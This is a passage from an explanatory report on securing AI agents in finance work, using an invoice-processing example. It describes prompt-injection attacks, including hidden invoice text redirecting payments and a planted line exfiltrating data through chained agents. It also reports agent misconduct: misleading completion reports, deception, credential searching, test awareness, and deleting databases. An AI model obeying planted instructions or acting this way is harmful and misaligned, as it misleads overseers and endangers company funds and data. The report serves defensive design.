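Whether that makes GPT-6.2 Astra safer depends on how people use it. Suppose the warehouse system is down on a Thursday night. The wholesaler's agent cannot check deliveries, so it compares each invoice only with its purchase order, posts 200 of them and reports that all 200 matched. The agent hasn't stolen or deleted anything, but on Friday the finance manager releases payment for goods that nobody has counted. An agent that overreached slightly more often but mentioned the missing warehouse data might have cost the company less.

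OpenAI's remedy is worth copying, but most companies will have to write their own version because OpenAI added its instructions to Codex. An invoice agent that runs on a company's own software needs similar instructions, such as one to list every check it could not complete. As a backup, the agent software can attach a list of failed tool calls to every report, which takes little programming and works even if the model does not report the failures.

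### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

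The decision counts in OpenAI's favour. A release test means little if no product ever fails it, and OpenAI gave up a launch in a very competitive market because of this one. The decision is also some evidence that the numbers in its cards affect decisions. But outsiders do not know the pass mark or how far below it GPT-6.1 Astra fell, so they cannot tell how comfortably GPT-6.2 Astra passed seven weeks later.

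A higher version number does not guarantee better behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was the later model but evidently the worse one in the respects that matter for an agent with credentials, a problem OpenAI caught before release. GPT-6.2 Astra had a smaller decline in its reporting, and OpenAI released it to customers with a warning in the card. A company that switches to each new model on release day would have adopted the fault without noticing, unless somebody had read the card.

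### Fewer faults per task, more faults in total

A company can end up with more errors after switching to a model that makes fewer per task. Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, or 10 a year. A new model cuts the rate to 1 in 4,000, so the company also gives the agent its expense claims, credit notes and supplier queries. The agent now handles 100,000 tasks a year and makes 25 serious errors.

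The number of faults is the fault rate multiplied by the number of tasks, so a fourfold increase in tasks cancels a fourfold improvement in the rate. In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 1 serious flag in about 740 tasks to 1 in about 1,600, and would be cancelled once the number of tasks had slightly more than doubled. Volume could easily grow that much, because people tend to use agents more as they become faster and better. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scores higher than Sol and takes about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75.

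The cost of each fault can also rise. A company that trusts its agent more will be inclined to let it do more, perhaps edit supplier records as well as read them. If the average error cost £500 before and costs £1,000 now, the expected yearly loss rises from £5,000 (10 × £500) to £25,000 (25 × £1,000), although the model is four times as reliable. Human checking probably weakens too, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in one invoice in four thousand is more tempted to click "approve" than one who finds a mistake in every thousand.

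A fair objection to this calculation is that people were already doing the other 90,000 tasks. If clerks made a serious error in 1 of every 500, they made 180 a year, and the company's total has fallen from 190 to 25. On those figures, the agent is a clear improvement. The objection is weaker where the work is new, since many tasks are worth doing only when an agent makes them cheap. It is also weaker if the agent's errors cluster. A clerk's errors are mostly scattered, but an agent can repeat one mistake many times, so all 25 could occur in the same week.

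So the fault rate in a system card is only one of the numbers a company needs. The company controls the others, which are how many tasks the agent does and how much damage each task can cause. It should recheck them whenever it extends the agent's work, even if the model has not changed.

### What a developer's test cannot tell a deployer

OpenAI describes its replay of staff tasks as a signal about its own internal use and warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety elsewhere. In those tasks, the staff were writing software. The office tests used email and sales programs. Neither setting resembles a ledger with 15 years of duplicate supplier records and a hastily written tool.

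Differences between systems can make the same behavior more or less harmful. Astra's tendency to search for credentials does no harm in a system that contains no stray credentials, but could be ruinous in one with an administrator's password in a shared folder. A developer can measure the tendency, but only the deployer can find out which credentials are exposed in its own system.

The safeguards differ too. Many of OpenAI's figures describe the model without the protections OpenAI adds in its products, so they are pessimistic for a Codex user and perhaps about right for a company that runs its own agent software without such protections. Sometimes the model is also different. Fable 5 has filters for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, and in Anthropic's apps a request that triggers one goes to an Opus model instead. An invoice agent will seldom trigger a filter, but an agent that investigates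 security alerts might, and the Fable 5 test scores do not describe the Opus model.

Developers' safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use and stops activity that looks unauthorised, which it acknowledges sometimes includes legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but for companies that connect their own software through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. If a payment run halts halfway, someone has to establish which invoices it has already handled. Testing the model's behaviour doesn't show how often these interruptions will happen.

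Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and their reasoning has become harder to monitor, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges in Astra's case. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be of how a model will perform in real work.

A company can and should run its own tests on its own tools and data (see the later discussion of the written policy), but ruling out rare faults takes many tests. If an agent processes 300 test invoices without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 100, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 4,000, the wholesaler would need about 12,000 test invoices without a serious error. For most companies, restricting what a faulty run can do is cheaper than testing on that scale.

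## What should an agent be permitted to do, and how is that enforced?

An organisation can restrict an agent only if its systems can tell the agent apart from the people it works for. Often they can't, because people have given the agent their own logins. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that this is now common with both personal and company logins.

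### An account of its own

Suppose the wholesaler sets up its invoice agent with the login of Dana, a clerk in accounts payable. The agent can then open everything Dana can, including a shared drive full of contracts. Three months later an auditor asks who posted a £6,000 invoice from an unknown supplier at 2.14 on a Sunday morning, and the ledger's log shows Dana's name. Dana says the agent did it. That may well be true, but a clerk who had committed fraud would say the same, and the auditor can't tell from the log which of them posted the invoice. The company also can't switch off the agent without locking Dana out.

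If the agent has its own account and records whom it is acting for, the log entry reads like "invoice agent, for Dana, invoice 4471". The auditor can separate the clerk's work from the agent's, and the IT department can cancel one credential without affecting the other. Security specialists call this non-repudiation, meaning that whoever carried out a transaction cannot credibly deny it later. NIST singles out financial transactions as an area that requires it, and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under that employee's account has the same problem as one with a borrowed password.

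When an agent acts for a named person, it should also be limited to the permissions they both hold. If Dana may not edit supplier records, the agent should not edit them at Dana's request, even if it may do so for somebody else. AWS's *Preparing for agentic AI*, guidance for financial firms, recommends tying an agent's authority to the caller's permissions in this way. Otherwise, anyone who can instruct the agent effectively gains its permissions.

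Separate accounts show who did what, but not who is responsible for it. A person has to be responsible, because nobody can discipline an agent. No clerk is present on overnight runs, so the log should name the manager who owns the process.

### Credentials that expire

The quickest credential to set up is usually an API key, a long password that one program uses to call another. NIST objects that such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and that it typically gives access to far more of a service than the agent needs. People also leave keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs, which is how PocketOS's agent found its token.

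A short-lived token reduces both problems. For the wholesaler, it could work like this:

1. The agent software proves to a token service which program it is. SPIFFE, an existing standard, gives running programs an identity that other systems can verify.
2. The token service checks what the agent may do for this person and issues a token that works only on the ledger, only for posting invoices, and only for ten minutes. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without knowing their password, already supports tokens of this kind.
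3. The agent software attaches the token to the tool call, and the ledger checks it before acting.
4. The token expires, and a copy left in a log is useless.

A thief could still use the token during those ten minutes. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a copied token is not enough. Neither measure limits what the rightful holder can do with the token. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, and it could have done the same with a ten-minute token that had the same permissions.

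Some long-lived passwords will remain because older accounting software accepts nothing else. These belong in a secret store, a program that keeps credentials encrypted and releases them only to approved software. The agent software can fetch the password and add it to the request without including it in the text the model receives, so the model can't repeat it in an email. The agent also has no reason to ask users for a password in chat. NIST warns that when agents ask users for more information, they can end up asking for passwords.

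The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity that is tied to facts a system can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checked again at every critical operation. If somebody alters the agent, the check fails and the company can isolate it. The check would also catch a model change that nobody at the company had reviewed. Full verification will probably be hard when the model runs on its developer's servers, since the customer sees only a version name and has to trust that it always refers to the same model.

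### Passing work to another agent

The invoice agent might pass each PDF to a second agent that only extracts figures. If it also passes on its own credential, the second agent can post to the ledger, and the log attributes both agents' actions to one actor. The second agent should instead get a new token that only allows it to read that PDF, and the log should record the whole chain, from Dana to the invoice agent to the second agent. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry this information along the chain and reduce the authority at each step.

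Even with a narrow token, the second agent can cause harm, because it returns text to an agent that can post invoices. That text can include a planted instruction along with the figures (the next section covers this problem).

### Where the standards stand

NIST has not yet produced a standard for agent identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began work on the subject in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, describes the intended result as a practical guide, tested in the NCCoE's laboratories with products that companies can already buy.

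The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference session description *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has published a summary of them, but its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI), still has a request for comments to help decide the project's scope. Meanwhile, NIST has released smaller pieces. On 15 September it finalised guidance on keeping tokens away from attackers (NIST, 2026), which applies to both agents and ordinary software. On 27 October it published a second blog post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

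A company has little reason to wait for the rest. NIST argued in its August post that existing standards already support narrow, short-lived credentials, and that most bad practices around agents are old mistakes that security teams know how to avoid.

### From roles to tasks

Least privilege is the rule that an actor holds only the permissions its work requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised it in 1975, but most companies use a looser version, giving each role a fixed set of permissions because nobody has time to change a person's access for each task. An accounts clerk, for example, has all day every permission that accounts clerks ever need.

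That excuse is weaker for an agent, because its tasks arrive as text. A program can read each task, grant the permissions it needs and withdraw them when the task ends. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested such task-scoped permissions on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company.

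The system grants permissions in three layers. First, a fixed ceiling limits the permissions available to each department. Then a small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the work requires. Finally, a set of rules bans certain combinations of permissions. Noyan used the remaining 100 tasks for testing and weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. An agent with all 15 permissions had an exposure score of 31.

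Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of that exposure, and ceilings with the task classifier removed 84.4%. The average task kept about 22 points of exposure under the ceilings alone and about 5 with the classifier added. Both percentages are inflated because the baseline gives every agent every permission, which few companies would do. Measured against department ceilings, a fairer baseline, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure. But the measure counts removing a permission as a gain even when the task needed it, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

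The system also withheld too many permissions. With the ceilings and the classifier together, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. No version met both conditions Noyan had set in advance for real use, which were that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that precision be at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten granted permissions are correct).

At matching settings, the small classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger, general-purpose model that Noyan gave only six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. On this evidence, a company still has to choose between fewer interruptions and less exposure.

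All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier performs under attack. Noyan acknowledges that a poisoned task description will lead the classifier to grant too much access. The wholesaler can avoid much of this risk by having its own software write the description ("process the invoice in message 881"), never using text from the supplier's email.

The wholesaler probably doesn't need a classifier. Its agent does the same job thousands of times, so a person can write down the permissions for that job once. A classifier is more useful for a general office assistant, which might summarise a contract one hour and query a sales database the next.

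### Harmless permissions that combine

A permission can look harmless when a reviewer considers it alone. The wholesaler might let an agent edit supplier records, because somebody has to keep addresses up to date, and prepare payments, because a manager releases them. With both permissions, the agent could redirect a payment, and the manager might release it without noticing the change.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege misses this kind of risk because it covers only what each identity can access. "Least autonomy" also covers what an agent can bring about through others. For instance, splitting the two jobs between two agents does not fully solve the wholesaler's problem, because the first agent writes the account number that the second uses to prepare a payment.

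Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their permissions span enough of the company. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. To measure the span, Parisel gives any two resources a distance:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

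*D* is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, with 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. Two records in different departments are therefore at least 0.5 apart, while two records inside finance are at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 apart. An arrow appears only if the largest distance between the relevant permissions reaches a threshold the company chooses.

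This works badly for the wholesaler. Parisel suggests one threshold, the smallest distance that crosses a boundary between departments. The supplier-records agent and the payment agent could together redirect every payment, but if both work only inside finance, they fall below this threshold and the graph shows no arrow between them. Parisel does say that the distance does not measure how serious an action is, and leaves the shared record itself to ordinary controls. The theory is a useful reminder to look for chains of agents across a large company, but its only support is an illustrative example, with no measurements from real companies.

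The accounting rule of segregation of duties bars any one actor from both starting and approving a transaction. If an agent prepares payments, someone else must control where they go, and a different person must release them. The three-way match, which checks an invoice against the purchase order and delivery record, needs the same separation. An agent that can create purchase orders or alter delivery records can make any invoice match, so it should have read-only access to both. The person who releases the agent's payments, such as a finance manager, should not also be able to configure it, because they could then widen its permissions and control the whole payment process.

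AWS recommends segregation of duties for agents and "maker-checker" verification, in which one party prepares an action and another checks it. It allows an agent to supervise critical actions, but this check is weaker if both agents use the same model. Segregation of duties works in accounting because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same fraud, but two copies of a model that read the same misleading invoice may well make the same mistake. For changes to bank details, a person should confirm the new details by phoning the supplier on a number already in the company's records.

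Software can also ban combinations of permissions automatically, but crude bans block legitimate tasks. One of Noyan's rules removes an agent's ability to send web requests if it can also read a database, because an agent with both abilities could leak data. These rules added nothing when the classifier worked. Noyan then assumed that an attacker had bypassed the classifier, and applied the rules directly to the department ceilings. They cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both abilities in the forbidden pair.

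Noyan proposes letting a task use either permission, then blocking it if it tries to use the other. This sounds right but is untested. By comparison, the wholesaler's ban blocks almost no necessary work, because processing an invoice never requires changing the supplier's bank details.

### The invoice agent's permission table

The wholesaler can now write down its agent's permissions. This table covers only what the agent can access. The actions that need approval and the limits on amounts come later.

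| System | Read | Write | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Messages and attachments | Mark a message as processed; send a query to the address in the supplier's record | Delete or forward messages; open other mailboxes |
| Supplier records | Name, payment terms, status | Nothing | Create a supplier; change bank details or contact address |
| Purchase orders | Orders for the supplier in question | Nothing | Create, change or close an order |
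| Warehouse records | Deliveries against the order | Send a query to warehouse staff | Change a delivery record |
| Ledger | Supplier accounts, accounting codes | Draft and post matched invoices in the open month | Delete entries; post to a closed month |
| Payment batch | Its own additions | Add a posted debt | Change an account number; release the batch |
| Bank | Nothing | Nothing | Any access |
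| Agent's own settings and logs | Nothing | Nothing | Change its tools, permissions or logs |

The last column of the table is for administrators and testers, since the systems should refuse anything the table doesn't allow, whether or not it is listed as forbidden. An administrator who wants to add a permission later can see which ones the company left out on purpose, and a tester can try each forbidden action with the agent's credential and confirm that it fails.

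Reading and writing need separate permissions because an agent spends most of its time reading. It needs only a read-only token while it compares the invoice with the order and the delivery. Once they match, the agent software can request a second token for posting. If the company later wants an agent to answer suppliers who ask when they'll be paid, it can give that agent only the reading permissions.

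Even read access should be narrow. In Noyan's test, a single permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess that the classifier granted. The permission was too broad because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. The wholesaler's agent, for example, doesn't need to see bank account numbers. An ordinary program can compare the number on an invoice with the one on file and return only "same" or "different". If the accounting system can't hide individual fields, the company has to choose between a small connecting program and a broader permission.

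Test and production systems need different credentials, and the test credentials must not work in production. This rule would have saved PocketOS's database. The test system should contain invented suppliers and have no route to the real mail server, or a test run could email a query to 300 real companies. Keeping the test system up to date takes work, so people are tempted to test on the live one.

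The agent must also be unable to interfere with the enforcement. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four popular open-source agents that run on the user's own machine. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code can therefore interfere with the file access controls.

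Operating systems have long protected permission checks from tampering by running them separately from the programs they restrict. The wholesaler can do the same by putting the checks in a program with its own account, preferably on another server, and denying the agent any access to it. This matters most for an agent that can write and run code, because it has more ways to tamper with its own checks than an invoice agent with eight fixed tools.

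### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

An agent that keeps stopping for lack of a permission saves little time, and staff who find it useless may go back to lending it their passwords. Noyan's results give this objection some support. The agent lacked a permission it needed in 23% of the 100 test tasks, though the true rate for similar work could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. At 23%, a company whose employees give a general assistant 200 tasks a day would have 46 interruptions, which would take more than two hours of staff time at three minutes each.

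Noyan arrived at the 23% by checking only whether the permissions granted matched those on the label, and no agent carried out the tasks. The figure is therefore not quite a failure rate, since a real agent might find another permitted way to finish, or fail even with every permission it needed. Training the classifier took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor, so the computing is cheap, but somebody still has to write the policy, keep it up to date and deal with refused requests. Noyan gives no figure for that labour, which is probably the larger expense.

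NIST says that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing credentials. The same is surely true of employees. If the IT department takes two days to grant the agent access to a new warehouse system, Dana will paste in a password rather than wait. Asking a person to approve each extra permission doesn't solve this either, because people who see constant requests learn to click "allow".

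The objection is a good one against permissions that software guesses for unpredictable work, but it is weak against the table above, because an invoice agent's needs are stable and it can do its job without most of what the table forbids. The company will still get some entries wrong. It can find them by first running the narrower permissions in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, in which the system logs the actions it would have refused but lets them through. After a few weeks, the log might show that the agent needs to read credit notes, and the company can add that permission before enforcing the narrower permissions. Observe-only mode doesn't reduce the risk while it runs, so the wholesaler should enforce the "Forbidden" column from the first day and use the mode only to test the rest of the table.

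## How can an agent read untrusted text without obeying it?

The permission table stops the wholesaler's agent from editing a supplier's bank details, but the agent must still read whatever arrives in the invoice mailbox. Suppose the sender of an invoice for office chairs adds a line of pale grey type at the foot of the page, telling any software that processes the document to send payment to a new account. A clerk who spotted the line would wonder why a supplier had written instructions for software, but a model may act on them because it receives the wholesaler's instructions, the email and the PDF as one stream of text.

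In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers can label the email as data, but the label is just more text for the model to predict from. David C concludes that developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders may always be able to trick it into misusing its privileges.

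A company can use training and filters to make attacks fail more often. It can also design the agent so that a deceived model can do little harm, which is usually the stronger protection.

### Training the model

Developers train models to keep to the user's task when a document contains planted instructions. This training is probably a large part of why newer models are harder to hijack, and customers benefit from it without doing anything. But it has not eliminated the risk. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

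Training can also teach a model to ignore text that it needs. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) examined cases where Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had obeyed planted text. With a training method called SecAlign, the model processed the text faithfully in 54.0% of those cases. With another defence, DefensiveTokens, it did so in 26.8% and ignored the text in 60.3%. A test that counts only successful attacks would count ignoring the text as a good result. But invoices often contain legitimate instructions, such as "deduct last month's £200 credit", and a model that ignores them will post the wrong amount.

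### Filtering the text

A filter is a separate program, often a model, that scans incoming text and blocks or removes anything resembling a planted instruction. EFR recommends stripping hidden metadata and prompt-like patterns from documents before the agent receives them. A simple check for barely visible text might catch the grey line.

However, attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The filter blocked every attack in a standard fixed set, but 28.0% succeeded after another model reworded them using only information about which earlier attacks had worked. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one would probably have resisted more of the attacks that got past the filter. Even so, the rise from zero shows that testing a filter on a fixed set of attacks reveals little about how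 well it works.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and let the content determine what the agent did. The wholesaler's software should therefore name the action when it writes the agent's task, which takes almost no extra effort. For example, it should write "post the invoice in message 881 if it matches its order" rather than "deal with the new messages".

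Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a policy for the task, withstood the reworded attacks in the same experiment. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that standard attacks succeeded against Progent 4.2% of the time and attacks adapted to it 2.6%, though the adapted attacks all came from one hand-written template. Progent's task is easier than a filter's because it only has to detect a forbidden action, however the attacker words the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) accordingly advises companies never to rely on a reviewing model alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

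### Separating the reader from the actor

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In David C's simple version, a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails the wholesaler cannot post to its ledger, so a model that has just read the stranger's email should not be able to either.

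One solution is to decide the agent's tool calls before it reads the untrusted message. A model that sees only the trusted task writes a list of calls, such as "read message 881, look up the supplier, fetch the order, post the invoice", and the agent software refuses any call that is not on the list. An instruction in the message then cannot add an edit to the supplier's record, but it can still corrupt the values used in the planned calls, such as the amount.

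In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed a stricter design that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, so the privileged model can write "compare AMOUNT with the order total" without seeing the value. Ordinary software fills in the value when the tool call runs.

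Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email the details to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, instructions in a malicious file can make it email other files to the attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and can return only "yes" or "no" to whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice.

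### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines these ideas and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. For the wholesaler, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the task and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that extracts the invoice's details, looks up the supplier, order and delivery, and then posts or holds the invoice.
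2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, passes the PDF to the quarantined model. It labels the supplier's name, order number and amount that come back as "from message 881".
3. Labels follow the data. If the program calculates a total from the PDF and the purchase order, the total carries both labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. If one rule requires the account number for a payment to come from the supplier's record, a number from the PDF fails the check.

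Ordinary permissions can't express that last rule, because they cover only what the agent may do, not where it got its information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also works outside the model, so a company can use it with a model whose internals it can't see.

The labels also protect confidential data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a two-model agent without labels. Planted text leads the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as part of its plan. A check on labels stops this, but it can still miss a leak through the program's choices. If the program takes one path when a private value is 1 and another when it is not, an outsider who sees which path it took learns whether the value is 1.

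### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The paper measured usefulness on a separate set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, with no attacks. The last column shows multi-CaMeL, the paper's extension of CaMeL for groups of agents.

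| Tasks completed | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

CaMeL reduced usefulness by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Those two had already resisted nearly every attack without it, so on these figures a company with a current model would lose a good deal of usefulness for almost no measured gain in security. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection against added actions does not depend on the model resisting new attacks.

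*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports results less favourable to CaMeL. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with the filter and only 27.5% with CaMeL. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had about 40 cases, and the difference in attack success between the two defences may be only two attacks. The attacks were also not adapted to the filter, and filters do worst against attacks that are.

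Much of the lost usefulness comes from having to write the whole plan before seeing any data. The wholesaler's original agent decided on the spot to ask the warehouse about the ten missing chairs. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already has a branch for short deliveries. A programmer can foresee most invoice problems, but an agent that repairs servers often can't know its next step until it reads an error log.

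Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that general-purpose agents need to change their plans as they work. They note that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test, require a change of plan, so such tests understate how much a fixed plan limits an agent. They suggest having a model review each proposed change in a short, structured form, without seeing the outside text that prompted it. This is a reasonable compromise, but they offer no measurements of how well it works.

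A badly chosen rule can block legitimate actions and still allow attacks. One CaMeL rule for payments required the recipient to come from the user's request. It would block a legitimate request to pay an emailed bill, yet allow a payment to the right person for an amount that an attacker had inflated. The wholesaler needs a rule for each value. The account number must come from the supplier's record, and the price must come from the purchase order.

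### Where the designs of 2026 still struggle

Passing work between agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Someone had planted a line in the applicant database asking for the data to be emailed to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted line, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted those instructions and added the outside email to its plan.

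Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. No attack succeeded against it in the main test. If the wholesaler's invoice agent used a second agent to extract figures, the same rule would help, because the figures should come back as data and never as part of a new instruction.

Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to protect. A company might use one to operate old accounting software that other programs can't connect to. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for every screen that might appear. An attacker could still steer the agent into the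 wrong branch of the plan, for example with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable security gain from applying a CaMeL-style check to agents that run commands on a computer's command line. The check was a partial version without the separate quarantined model, so this is weak evidence about the full design. Progent reduced attacks by no more than chance could explain, and cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of four models. A defence built into the model did help. The results suggest that controls like CaMeL and Progent work best when each tool has one narrow purpose. It is easy to write a rule for "post this invoice", but harder to write one for a command line, where a single command can do almost anything.

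### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that can't rebuild its agents around CaMeL can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

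An attacker needs all three to plant an instruction, reach something valuable and do damage with it. Meta says an agent needs supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check, if its task requires all three. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session, provided the change breaks the path from A through B to C. For example, it could research a topic on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

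The rule covers only prompt injection. The Replit and PocketOS agents might both have satisfied it while holding permissions that let them delete a live database. Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege.

The wholesaler's agent fails the test. It reads strangers' emails (A), has access to the ledger and supplier records (B), and posts invoices, adds payments to the batch and writes to suppliers (C). It could comply by accepting invoices only from trusted senders, but attackers can take over a supplier's mailbox. Having a person approve every posting would also satisfy the rule, but it would take up much of the time the agent saves (the next section covers approvals). A third option is to split the agent in two.

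| Part | A: untrusted text | B: sensitive access | C: changes or messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reader | Yes | No | No |
| Processor | No, only checked fields | Yes | Yes |

The reader is a model with no tools, and the agent software starts a fresh session for each message. The reader returns the supplier, invoice number, order number, date, quantities, amounts and an accounting code. Ordinary software then checks every field, and its rules leave no room for a sentence in any of them. The supplier and order must already exist in the company's records, the accounting code must come from a fixed list, the amounts must be numbers, and the invoice number may have only a few letters and digits.

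The processor never receives the email or the PDF. A program can do the matching and posting, because the steps are the same every time. A second model can choose how to handle a mismatch, such as by holding the invoice or asking the warehouse, as long as it receives only the checked fields and the company's own records. It picks from standard messages instead of writing its own. The warehouse replies through a form that accepts only a quantity, and any reply from a supplier goes back through the reader.

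Meta's rule is meant to stop attackers from giving the processor instructions, and they can't do that through the numbers in the checked fields. A strict reader might still count those fields as untrusted, since an attacker can choose the numbers.

The redesign makes the agent less capable. An email disputing an old credit note, or an invoice without an order number, won't fit the fields and has to go to a clerk. If that happens with 1 in 20 of the wholesaler's 10,000 invoices a year, clerks will handle 500 that the original agent might have handled itself.

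### A thousand hostile documents

The value of the redesign is clearer over many documents than over one. If each hostile document has a probability *p* of deceiving the model, the formula used earlier for 15 attempts also gives the chance that at least one of *n* documents succeeds:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* were 0.1%, a fifth of the lowest rate in the public competition, the chance of at least one success after 1,000 hostile documents would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, it would be more than 99%. But *n* counts only hostile documents, and a wholesaler that receives 20 of them a year would have about a 2% chance of a successful attack that year at the 0.1% rate.

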